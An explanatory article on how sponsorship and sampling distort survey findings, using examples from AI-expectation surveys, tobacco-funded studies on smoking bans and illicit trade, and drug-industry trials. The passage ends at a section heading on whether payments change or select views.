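# Sponsors and samples in commercially funded surveys of AI expectations

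## How sponsors and samples can change a survey's result

Much of what the public reads about artificial intelligence (AI) comes from surveys, including estimates of how many businesses use it, what they earn from it, and when machines will match human abilities. A survey asks part of a group the same questions and uses the answers to estimate what the whole group does or thinks. Companies that sell AI, or advice about AI, pay for many of these surveys. Others rely on small panels of experts whom the organizers chose. The results of such surveys may be right, but they can also be far off even when every respondent is real and every calculation is correct.

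The sponsor of a study is whoever pays for it or publishes it to serve their own business or cause, such as a software company or a campaigning charity. Some sponsors run the survey themselves, while others pay another firm to carry it out, which makes it a commissioned survey. For example, Amazon, which sells AI services, has paid for counts of the businesses that use AI.

In the mid-1980s social scientists compared drug studies and found that the results correlated with the source of funding. *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) traces the term "funding effect" to that work. The term means the measured tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them. Researchers have since found the effect in other fields, including tobacco research, where companies paid for studies of secondhand smoke. It describes many studies taken together, and Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University,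 in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, said it holds "on a population scale, not on a one-to-one determinative scale". A reader who learns who paid for a survey therefore knows which way to look for error, but not whether there is any.

### From the population to the people who answer

Researchers seldom have a complete list of the group they want to describe, called the target population, so they draw their sample from a list of people or firms called the sampling frame. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter for American judges, collects court cases involving faulty frames. One court excluded a gunpowder company's survey about brands that was distributed at the company's own promotional booth at a shooting tournament. Another survey reached people at running events, who know running shoes better than most buyers do. That frame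 would exaggerate how widely buyers recognize a shoe's design, and nobody could reasonably estimate by how much.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Many surveys don't use probability samples. A hand-picked panel is a group of people the organizer chose by judgement or through contacts, rather than at random from a known list. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay.

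Even when a sample is well chosen, some of the people invited don't answer. The response rate is the share who do, and non-response bias is the error that arises when their views differ from those of the people who don't.

The effect is easy to calculate. Take 2,000 managers, of whom 1,000 think AI has paid off at their firm and 1,000 think it hasn't. The satisfied managers enjoy the subject and 30% of them answer; only 10% of the others bother. The survey collects 300 satisfied answers and 100 dissatisfied ones, and reports 75% where the truth is 50%. In general, if people who hold a view are r times as likely to be in the sample as people who don't, then

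odds of the view in the sample = r × true odds,

where the odds are the number who hold the view divided by the number who don't. Here r is 3, the true odds are 1 to 1, and the sample shows 3 to 1. For a true share p, the survey will show rp / (rp + 1 − p). With r still at 3, a true 5% comes out as 14%, a true 20% as 43% and a true 90% as 96%.

Neither the sample size nor the response rate appears in the formula. If the researchers invite two million managers, they get 400,000 answers and the same 75%. The response rate in the example was 20%. If 90% of the satisfied managers and 30% of the dissatisfied ones had answered, it would have been 60%, with the same wrong result. A 5% response rate does not bias the result if both groups are equally likely to answer. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main body in the United States, warns in its *Standard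 Definitions* that a response rate alone cannot show how much non-response error a survey has, or whether it has any. The value of r is nearly always unknown, since measuring it would mean knowing the views of people who never replied.

### Random error and bias

Two samples drawn in the same way from the same population will give slightly different answers by chance. This is random error, and its typical size is the standard error. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 respondents and 1.6 points with 1,000. The commonly reported margin of error is about twice the standard error.

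Bero (2018), in *Meta-research matters*, defines bias as a systematic deviation from the truth in results or inferences. Surveying more people does not reduce bias, but it makes the wrong answer look more precise.

COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to check survey results, because the US government kept its own count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys of American adults. By May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week overstated first doses by 17 points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. The smallest survey, run by Axios and Ipsos, was off by about 4 points. It had about 1,000 respondents per round, from a panel that Ipsos had recruited at random from postal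 addresses, and its stated range of uncertainty contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

The Facebook survey, on this reckoning, was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people. That sounds like a joke but the arithmetic is sound: ten people drawn at random have a standard error of about 16 points. Bradley and colleagues use a formula that splits the error of an average into three factors:

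error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the trait, N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ measures how much people differ. With some 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is about 32, and σ is about a half. A correlation of roughly 0.01 would then produce a 17-point error, and it would be too small to notice by looking through the respondents.

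*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to this work, objects that no single number can show whether a survey suits a purpose, and that a biased survey may still be good for following trends. The vaccine data only partly support these objections. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it also got the national trend wrong, though by May it ranked the states fairly well.

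### Where a sponsor can act

A sponsor doesn't need to invent answers to get a favourable number. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, point out that industry can influence a study at any stage, from the research question to the interpretation. Bero notes that in medicine, the standard checks on a study's methods don't detect how funding influenced the study.

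A sponsor's influence starts with the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of projects that food companies had sponsored. Of those projects, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% looked at highly processed food. Each project may still have been carried out well. Similarly, a seller of AI software could ask about hours saved but not about the hours staff spend correcting the output.

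A survey's result can also depend on the population it samples. "Businesses" can mean every firm in a country, only those with over 500 employees, or only those that already buy the product. Diamond and colleagues cite a painkiller maker's survey that tested whether people would confuse an established painkiller with a new one that looked similar. The survey questioned only users of the maker's own product, and the court wanted it to include users of other painkillers too.

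The sponsor or its contractor also chooses which respondents represent that population. Inside a company, the executive who bought an AI system and the clerk who works with it may give quite different accounts of it. Opt-in panels add another problem, because some members click through surveys for the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) measured this problem among 11,114 American adults. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. If 7% of a sample says yes to everything, a habit that 5% of the honest respondents have will come out at nearly 12%, while one that 60% have will come out at 63%. Screening with trap questions that have only one believable answer cut the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 questions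 to 1%. Matching names to voter records, a more expensive check, increased their share because it removed mostly genuine people.

Researchers disagree about how much this should count against opt-in panels. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the subject acknowledges that these panels can do as well as probability samples on broad questions such as presidential approval, and says they fail mainly with young adults and rare behaviours. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, go further and argue that random sampling is no longer a sign of accuracy. Pew, where Mercer works, runs a probability panel, while Enns and Marshall work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample.

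A survey question's wording includes whatever comes before it. *From Hootie to Harry (and Louise)* (Loomis, 2003) describes a poll for an association of American road builders. The pollster first asked respondents 20 questions that presented highways as a matter of national security and public infrastructure, then asked about a two-cent rise in the petrol tax to pay for roads, bridges and mass transit. Respondents favoured the rise by 64% to 34%, but the pollster did not ask them to choose between roads and other priorities, such as health care.

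After collecting answers, researchers can weight them, counting some respondents for more and others for less so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age. Weighting corrects only for the traits researchers include. The Facebook vaccine survey did not weight on education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau's survey did weight on education but was still off by 14 points.

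The headline a sponsor wants can influence how a survey is written and analyzed. Drive Research's *Guide to Custom PR Surveys*, written for companies that want press coverage, advises clients to think about the headlines they want before writing the questions, and to have spare headlines ready in case the data don't support the main one. Its example is a mortgage company that wants to report that home buyers are frustrated. The guide advises against a yes-or-no question because mildly annoyed people may say no. It recommends a scale from 1 ("not at all frustrated") to 5, so that if 20% choose 1, the company can announce that 80% felt at least some frustration. The guide also says that Drive Research staff look at the first 5% or so of responses and ask whether the data are "skewing in an unexpected direction". This is a sensible way to catch a broken questionnaire, but it is also a chance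 to change the questions after seeing early results.

Finally, a sponsor can decide whether to publish the results at all. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members who release results to the public to disclose the sponsor, the exact wording, the population, how the sample was recruited and the weighting. A reader can use that list to check most of the points above. If the results are not public, members must keep them confidential unless the client authorizes their release. Loomis asks, rhetorically, whether the road builders would have released a poll that went against the tax. He also observes that groups want accurate data when they use a poll to plan their own tactics, and that they are more likely to manipulate findings the more public the presentation is. A sponsor may therefore have more accurate results than the ones it publishes.

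### Publishing the best of five

Suppose a sponsor runs five honest surveys of identical design and publishes the highest result. If the surveys' random errors follow the usual bell curve, that result will be, on average, about 1.16 standard errors above the true value (0.56 for the higher of two surveys and 1.54 for the highest of ten). This selection inflates results more when samples are small. If the true share is 50%, the expected excess is nearly 6 points with 100 respondents per survey and under 2 points with 1,000. Both are within the usual margins of error for those sample sizes, 9.8 and 3.1 points, so nothing about the published survey would look odd.

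Instead of paying for five surveys and choosing the most flattering result, a sponsor can do nearly as well by choosing among five subgroups in one survey. If 1,000 respondents are split evenly among five regions that don't actually differ, the highest regional result will be about 4 points too high on average. A large sample protects only against this kind of selection among chance results. If the sponsor tries five wordings and keeps the most flattering, the advantage that comes from the wording is a bias that remains at any sample size.

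### Two meanings of AI optimism

People call a survey of opinion about AI "optimistic" for two unrelated reasons. Its respondents may be optimistic about benefits, meaning they expect AI to bring large gains, whatever the date, or they may give early forecasts, meaning they expect a given AI capability soon, whether or not they think it good. A researcher who expects human-level AI within five years can dread it, and an economist who thinks it is generations away can still expect large gains from office software.

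Sponsors also differ in whether they want survey results to show large benefits from AI or rapid progress. A company selling AI tools wants customers to believe in the returns, but a forecast that something far better will arrive in three years is less useful to it, since some buyers might wait. A group campaigning about the dangers of AI can use early dates but not optimism about the benefits. A developer raising money for data centres may well want both early dates and optimism.

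Samples can make the two results diverge in the same way. For example, a population might split evenly on each question, while a survey draws its panel from the guests at a conference on AI risk. If people who expect the technology soon are three times as likely as others to attend, and people who expect it to do much good are a third as likely as others, the odds formula gives a panel in which 75% expect the technology soon and 25% expect it to do much good.

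## Tobacco companies and the studies they paid for

The funding effect is clearer in tobacco research than in most fields. Cigarette makers have paid for studies of how smoking bans affect restaurants, how many cigarettes smugglers sell, and whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Researchers without tobacco funding have studied the same questions and often reached different answers.

### Restaurants and smoking bans

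In 1987 Beverly Hills, California, repealed its ban on smoking in restaurants, partly because of claims that the ban had cut their revenue by 30%. Those claims turned out to be unfounded, but tobacco companies and their allies kept predicting heavy losses from similar laws.

*Review of the quality of studies on the economic effects* (Scollo, Lal and colleagues, 2003) covers 97 studies of how smoke-free laws had affected, or would affect, restaurants, bars and similar businesses. Two assessors sorted the studies by method and conclusion. A postgraduate student then sorted them again without knowing the purpose of the review or who had paid for the studies. The three disagreed about the conclusion of only one study.

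Tobacco companies, or groups they supported, had funded 31 of the studies. Of these, 29 (94%) concluded that a ban had hurt business or would do so. The other two, a public opinion survey for Philip Morris and a focus-group report for Imperial Tobacco, drew no conclusion, so Scollo and colleagues classified them by their results. In other words, every tobacco-funded study that reached a conclusion reached the same one. Governments, health organizations and independent market research firms had paid for another 60 studies, and none of those found harm. The funding of the last six is unknown, and all six found harm. (The review's abstract credits the tobacco industry with supporting all the studies that found harm, but the paper's own counts establish this for only 29 of 35.)

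Of the 97 studies, 60 relied on what owners or customers had noticed or expected, and only 37 used records that an outside body had collected, such as sales tax receipts or employment figures. Harm appeared in 47% of the studies based on opinions and 19% of those based on records. This difference no longer looks like evidence against asking people once the studies are also split by funder.

| Who paid | Studies using records that found harm | Studies using opinions that found harm |
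|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies or groups they supported | 5 of 5 | 24 of 26 |
| Other known funders | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unknown | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

Within each row, the method makes almost no difference. Fourteen studies with other funding asked owners how sales had changed or would change, and none concluded that a ban was harmful. All 18 studies listed as tobacco-funded under the same heading concluded that it was. The owner surveys are the closest precedent for today's surveys of managers about AI, although a seller of AI wants good news from its respondents and a tobacco company wanted bad news.

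So the decision to ask owners cannot explain the split. The choice of owners, the wording, the timing and any decision to leave some results unpublished could all have contributed. A sponsor can influence the results considerably through timing alone, because owners interviewed before a law takes effect can only report what they fear, while those interviewed a year later have seen their takings. The review does not separate these explanations.

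Relying on opinions seems to have suited the tobacco companies. Opinions were the only evidence in 84% of the tobacco-funded studies and in half of those with other known funders. Scollo and colleagues also applied four tests of quality: whether a study used independent records, covered several years before the law and all the time since, allowed for long-term trends and random fluctuation, and allowed for the state of the economy. Twenty-one studies passed all four. None of them had tobacco funding or found harm, and four found that sales had risen.

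The reviewers had a cause of their own, since Scollo worked at a tobacco control centre. The paper acknowledges that public health researchers who found losses may not have submitted them for publication. Still, the score of 0 out of 60 is compatible with honest reporting. If bans have no effect and each study has a 1-in-40 chance of finding a loss by accident, 60 independent studies will all find no loss about 22% of the time. This does not rule out that a few studies went unpublished.

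Some of the more pessimistic findings still rest on weak methods. *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies*, a review of 37 studies on tourism, gives the example of a survey of Californian hotel managers whose authors did not check the managers' answers against financial data.

### Counting smuggled cigarettes

The accounting firm KPMG has estimated Europe's illicit cigarette trade for Philip Morris International (PMI) since 2006. The series, first called Project Star, began under an agreement between PMI and the European Union, which had earlier sued the company over smuggling. By 2013 the four major manufacturers were commissioning it jointly, according to KPMG (2014). The results matter to the manufacturers, who argue that high taxes and strict packaging rules help smugglers. *Illicit tobacco trade is ‘booming’* describes a leaked PMI presentation from 2013 that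 set out a plan to use this argument against plain packaging in Britain.

KPMG's method starts with legal sales. Survey teams then collect discarded packs and count those made for sale in other countries. Travellers brought some of these in legally, so KPMG uses interviews to estimate legal purchases abroad and subtracts them:

illicit packs = foreign packs − packs bought legally abroad

Every legal pack that the interviews miss therefore counts as illicit. The interviewers for the 2010 report asked only about cigarettes bought while travelling, so they could have missed the weekly shopping of people who live near a border. The teams collected packs in the largest cities, where tourists and foreign students discard many packs.

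Academic researchers provided an independent check for that year. They surveyed about 18,000 people face to face in 18 European countries, asked the smokers where their latest pack had come from, and asked to see it. Official estimates also exist for four of the countries. The figures are the illicit share of cigarettes smoked.

| Country | KPMG for PMI | Face-to-face survey | Official estimate |
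|---|---|---|---|
| France | 13.7% | 2.4% | 5–6% |
| Finland | 15.9% | 3.5% | 3–5% |
| Ireland | 19.3% | 4.6% | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 10.5% | 3.4% | 11% |

KPMG's figures were more than twice the official ones in France and Finland, where many smokers shop across the border. This is the error one would expect from the subtraction. But in Britain KPMG almost matched the government, while the independent survey's figure was less than a third of the official one. KPMG was also closer to the official figure in Ireland. People may not want to tell an interviewer that they buy smuggled cigarettes, even when the survey has no commercial interest behind it.

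*Tobacco industry data on illicit tobacco trade* (Gallagher, Evans-Reeves and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 35 assessments of industry-funded estimates, by KPMG and others, from several parts of the world. In 31, the assessors judged the industry's figures to be 17% to 337% higher than independent ones. The assessors found faults at every stage. A website sponsored by British American Tobacco applied results from five cities to the whole of Australia. Surveys that asked separately about counterfeit and contraband cigarettes could lead smokers to report the same counterfeit pack twice. In its 2012 report, KPMG switched from counting packs to counting cigarettes, which raised the estimate compared with earlier years, and the change would have been hard for readers to find.

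Even accurate numbers can mislead if a sponsor reports only the illicit share of sales. Suppose smokers buy 90 legal packs and 10 illicit ones, and a few years later 63 legal and 9 illicit. Smugglers are selling fewer packs, but their share has risen from 10% to 12.5%.

The count of 31 out of 35 probably overstates how often industry estimates are too high. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that people may mostly assess data that already look wrong, and two of the review's authors had also co-written one of the 35 assessments. Gallagher and colleagues add that independent researchers have used the same methods, including pack collection, with good results. In some places, there were no independent estimates for comparison. KPMG's reports for PMI were until recently the only estimates of Lithuania's illicit market, according to *Estimating the Size of Illicit Tobacco Market in Lithuania*.

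The dispute continues in France, where Philip Morris International announced in 2026 that 41.4% of the cigarettes smoked in 2025 were illicit. KPMG's wider figure for the "parallel market", which includes lawful purchases abroad, was 53.6%. *Parallel tobacco markets* (2026), a critique by anti-smoking campaigners, contrasts this with 17.7% from a study paid for by the French state. That study, summarized by Ben Lakhdar and Massin (2025) in *Synthese TAFE*, estimates how much of the tobacco consumed in France escapes French tax. Its estimate also includes lawful purchases abroad, so the comparable KPMG figure is 53.6%. The comparison is still inexact, since KPMG counts only cigarettes and the French study uses somewhat earlier data, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a threefold gap. The French state isn't neutral either, because a government that keeps raising tobacco taxes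 benefits from a low figure.

The campaigners also check whether the figures are consistent. By KPMG's figures, total cigarette consumption in France fell by only 3.9% between 2021 and 2025, while daily smoking "may have fallen" by 38.8%. If both are true, the remaining smokers must be smoking 57% more. This result depends heavily on the second number. If daily smoking had fallen by 20%, the implied increase would be only 20%. The campaigners call the calculation illustrative.

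Differences in wording are easier to judge. Gallagher and colleagues report that an industry-funded survey asked Australian shopkeepers whether they had "seen, read or heard about" illicit tobacco. Anyone who had read a newspaper story about smuggling could truthfully say yes. French public health bodies asked smokers about their most recent pack. Nearly 80% had bought it from a licensed tobacconist, and fewer than 1% reported buying from an illicit street seller, according to *Parallel tobacco markets*. The surveys covered different people in different countries, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But the Australian question mostly measures publicity, while the French one asks about an actual purchase, though some smokers will conceal it.

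### Disagreement about passive smoking

Review articles usually assess existing studies rather than collect new data, so two people reviewing the same subject in the same year have much the same evidence available. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine of them (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. These included 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations (94%) and 10 of the 75 other reviews (13%).

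Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The odds ratio for affiliation was 88.4. Before the adjustments it was about 94, since the odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2 among affiliated authors and 10 to 65 among the rest. These ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities, but affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to reach that verdict. No other factor in the analysis, including article quality, was associated with the conclusion.

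These numbers cannot show whether money changed anyone's mind. Ten reviews by unaffiliated authors also found no harm, so some people doubted the danger without being paid to, and a company could have hired an author who already held that view.

### Funding researchers who already agree

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company finds researchers whose views or methods already suit it, pays for their work and otherwise leaves them alone. The researchers don't have to falsify results or even feel pressure to please the company.

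The odds formula for biased samples applies to studies as well as people. Suppose 100 honest researchers each publish one study a year, and 20 of them use a method that tends to make a product look safe. The literature is 20% favourable. If a company gives those 20 enough money to publish four studies a year each, they produce 80, the other researchers still produce 80, and the literature is evenly split. Without the money, the 20 would have reported the same findings less often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the effect to grow over time, because funded researchers publish more, win promotion and gain influence over their field.

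A company can also choose research topics, as the food companies did with exercise. Tobacco companies promoted research into asbestos, a real cause of lung cancer, to draw attention away from cigarettes.

A company also doesn't need to fund the research it uses. O'Connor had earlier built a formal model of the tobacco companies' strategy with James Weatherall and Justin Bruner. In the model, scientists test two options and share their results. Policymakers run no tests and learn from the scientists, but also from a propagandist who passes on only the genuine results that favour the worse option. The policymakers can settle on the wrong option even if they correctly weigh everything they receive, and even while the scientists settle on the right one.

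For example, suppose scientists have run 40 honest studies of a harmful product, and 12 of them, by bad luck, found no harm. An official reads ten at random, of which seven found harm and three didn't. The company then sends the official the other nine that found no harm. The official has now read 19 studies, and 12 of them found no harm. Small studies help the company most, just as small samples help a sponsor that publishes the most favorable of five surveys.

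### How far the comparison with technology goes

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies already influence research in these ways. Google, Facebook and Twitter, for example, funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing false stories. The work may be useful, but it treats misinformation as a problem of user behavior and does not address the platforms' design.

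Their most precise example concerns statistical thresholds. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect, is below 5%. Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted a looser 10% in a study of benefits to well-being. In joint research on the 2020 US election, researchers applied a stricter correction because they were testing many outcomes. One result was a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The correction raised its p-value from 1.5% to 7.6%, so the researchers called it not significant, although it would have passed the 10% test. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove intent.

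All this is evidence that the mechanisms exist in technology research, but it doesn't measure how much they matter. For tobacco, Scollo and colleagues could measure this by sorting 97 studies by funder. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Facebook has published an account of a successful attempt to reduce hate speech but, as far as they know, none of a failed attempt. They think some earlier attempts probably failed, but outsiders can't check.

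*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent demands for firmer evidence before governments regulate AI with the 1965 testimony of a cancer doctor who urged Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The statements sound alike, but people can ask for more evidence in good faith, and the paper describes those who do so over AI as a diverse group. The tobacco precedent is a reason to ask who is calling for delay, but it doesn't show whether the evidence on AI is strong enough.

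The greatest difference between tobacco companies and the sponsors of AI surveys is that tobacco companies spent decades hiding and obscuring research on the harm their products did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a similar charge against Meta, citing four employees who gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including in its virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. That dispute is about product safety, though, and few people accuse the sponsors of AI surveys of hiding a harm they know about. A software company that publishes optimistic results from a survey of its customers may well believe them.

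Tobacco companies also wanted the same answer from nearly every study, whereas the sponsors of AI surveys want different answers. The gap between 94% and zero is far larger than any gap researchers have measured in drug trials, so it would be a poor guide to the size of the error in a survey about AI.

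## Drug companies, clinical trials and expert opinion

Medicine is a better guide than tobacco to the usual size of a funding effect. Drug companies pay for an estimated 70% of clinical trials (Oostrom, 2024, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*). Many of the drugs they test work, so a favourable result is often correct. Trials also have safeguards that opinion surveys lack. Staff assign patients to treatments at random, and in many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which drug.

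Even so, the funder makes a difference. Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues measured how much in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), written for Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies with other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

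Sponsored studies reported favourable results on efficacy (how well the treatment worked) 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The 95% confidence intervals for these risk ratios, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, are 1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

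To convert the ratio of 1.27 into a count, we have to assume how often independent studies are favourable. If 50 in 100 are, then about 64 in 100 sponsored studies will be (50 × 1.27 = 63.5), or between 59 and 69 across the interval. A reader who rejected all 64 because a company had paid for them would mostly be rejecting results that independent researchers would also have reported. If 30 in 100 independent studies are favourable, the sponsored figure is 38.

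Some reports of the same effect give much larger figures because, like the study of passive-smoking reviews, they use odds ratios. Lexchin and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found an odds ratio of 4.05. If 70% of independent studies were favourable, that would mean 90% of sponsored studies were favourable, a risk ratio of only 1.29. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of trials with mixed funding.

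The evidence that sponsored studies report side effects more favourably is weaker than it once looked. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) summarizes the previous edition of Cochrane's review, in which sponsored studies were 1.87 times as likely to report favourable findings on harm. By 2017 the estimate had fallen to 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true difference could be large, zero or in the opposite direction.

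The effect was much larger when two manufacturers had opposing interests. In the previous edition, studies were 4.64 times as likely to favour a drug when its maker funded them as when the comparison drug's maker did. But that estimate comes from very few studies, and its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10.

### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

Careless methods are the obvious suspect, but Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomized patients, concealed upcoming assignments from recruiting staff or followed patients up. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that an industry bias exists which the standard checks can't explain. (Not everyone accepts the label: Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical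 research?*, would abandon the notion of funding bias altogether.)

One possible explanation is that companies choose weak comparators, the treatments they test their drugs against. Suppose a new drug and an older rival each help 50 patients in 100, while a dummy pill helps 35. The new drug would beat the dummy pill but only tie with the rival, even if both trials were flawless. Oostrom found that companies do test their drugs against weaker competitors. They also tend to fund trials of more effective drugs, so part of Cochrane's 27% may reflect better drugs rather than bias.

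Oostrom avoided both problems by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. The data came from 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, a competitor of Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug's measured advantage over the dummy pill, or over the least effective drug in the trial, was 49% larger when its maker was involved.

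Most of this difference came from unpublished trials. Companies were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug had done well in it, and the difference shrank when Oostrom added the unpublished results. Dosage, trial length and the patients' age and initial illness explained little of it, although sponsors may have varied things that the data don't record. The difference was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes disappointing trials harder to hide.

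A sponsor can also choose which outcomes to emphasize. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of significance. But Cochrane's reviewers found no more selective reporting of outcomes in sponsored studies than in others, so selective reporting may be a fault of medical research in general. Oostrom used the same outcomes for every trial, so the 49% doesn't include any gain from switching them.

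Finally, authors can write conclusions that are stronger than their results. Results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others (interval 0.70 to 0.98). If they agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. This is the easiest problem for a reader to catch, because the result and the conclusion are in the same paper.

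Having university authors does not guarantee that a study is independent of its sponsor. In *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet*. They found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

### From trials to opinions

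Many of the people who run trials also have personal financial ties to drug companies. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* found such ties for 231 of 397 lead researchers (58%), including payments for advice and speeches. Many experts with such ties also write treatment guidelines, sit on committees and publish commentaries. In these roles they judge other people's evidence, which is closer to answering an expert survey than to running a trial.

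Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, combined studies of four kinds of document. They compared how often documents with and without financial conflicts of interest, such as consulting fees or company funding, recommended a drug or device. They also calculated a "number needed to read", which is the number of conflicted documents someone would have to read in place of unconflicted ones to find one extra favourable recommendation.

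| Type of document | Number compared | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Number needed to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93–1.69) | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 (0.99–1.45) | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91–7.55) | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97–1.49) | 8.3 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09–1.44) | 7.1 |

Every estimate is above 1, but the intervals for the four separate estimates all include 1, which would mean no difference. Only the interval for the combined estimate excludes 1, and Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

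Opinion pieces, such as editorials and letters, have the largest estimate and by far the widest interval. The risk ratio and the number needed to read together imply that about 27% of unconflicted opinion pieces were favourable, against about 70% of conflicted ones. A larger gap would make sense for opinion pieces, since an editorial writer has more freedom than a committee following a set procedure, but the data are too limited to be sure.

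The closest match to an expert survey is a separate analysis of 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, which help regulators decide whether to approve a drug or device. Members with financial conflicts voted for approval 1.14 times as often as members without them (interval 1.07 to 1.21). If 60 in 100 unconflicted members vote yes, about 68 in 100 conflicted members do. The gap is real but small compared with the usual differences of opinion on any committee.

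These ratios could be too high or too low. Fifteen of the 21 studies did not deal adequately with confounding, so the documents they compared could differ in something besides money. If the most promising drugs attract both more company ties and more recommendations, the two will be correlated even if nobody's judgement has shifted. Eleven studies relied on what authors had disclosed, so any conflicted author who disclosed nothing was counted as unconflicted, which probably narrowed the gap. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that 53% of the 254 authors of 45 guidelines had conflicts, but only one guideline included a statement about them.

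### Two disputes over drug safety

The gaps are much wider in studies that start from a public controversy. In 1995 several articles questioned the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs. In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) sorted authors by their position on the drugs and asked about their finances. Among supporters of the drugs, 96% had financial relationships with the manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics.

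Wang, McCoy and colleagues (2010), in *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, did a similar study of a diabetes drug. A 2007 analysis had linked rosiglitazone to heart attacks, and Wang and colleagues classified 180 authors who had commented on the question by their position. Of the 31 who said the drug did not raise the risk, 27 (87%) had ties to its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, compared with 13 of the 65 (20%) who said it did. The other 84 were neutral.

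The 87% is the share of the drug's defenders who had ties to GlaxoSmithKline. A smaller share of the authors with ties defended the drug: 27 of the 40 who took a side (68%). Of the 56 authors who took a side and had no known tie, only 4 (7%) defended it. Ties were therefore a strong clue to an author's position, although 13 of the 40 tied authors criticized the drug.

Readers often could not tell from an article whether its authors had conflicts of interest. Only 108 of the 202 articles had a conflict-of-interest statement. Wang and colleagues searched the authors' other publications and the internet, and found 21 articles with undisclosed conflicts, including three that had declared none.

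It was also not possible to tell who was right from the ties. In July 2007 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. Two years later a large trial found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs. The FDA requested an independent re-examination of the data, which confirmed the result, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The defenders, most of whom had ties to the manufacturer, seem to have been closer to the truth than the 2007 vote suggested.

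### Do payments change views or select them?

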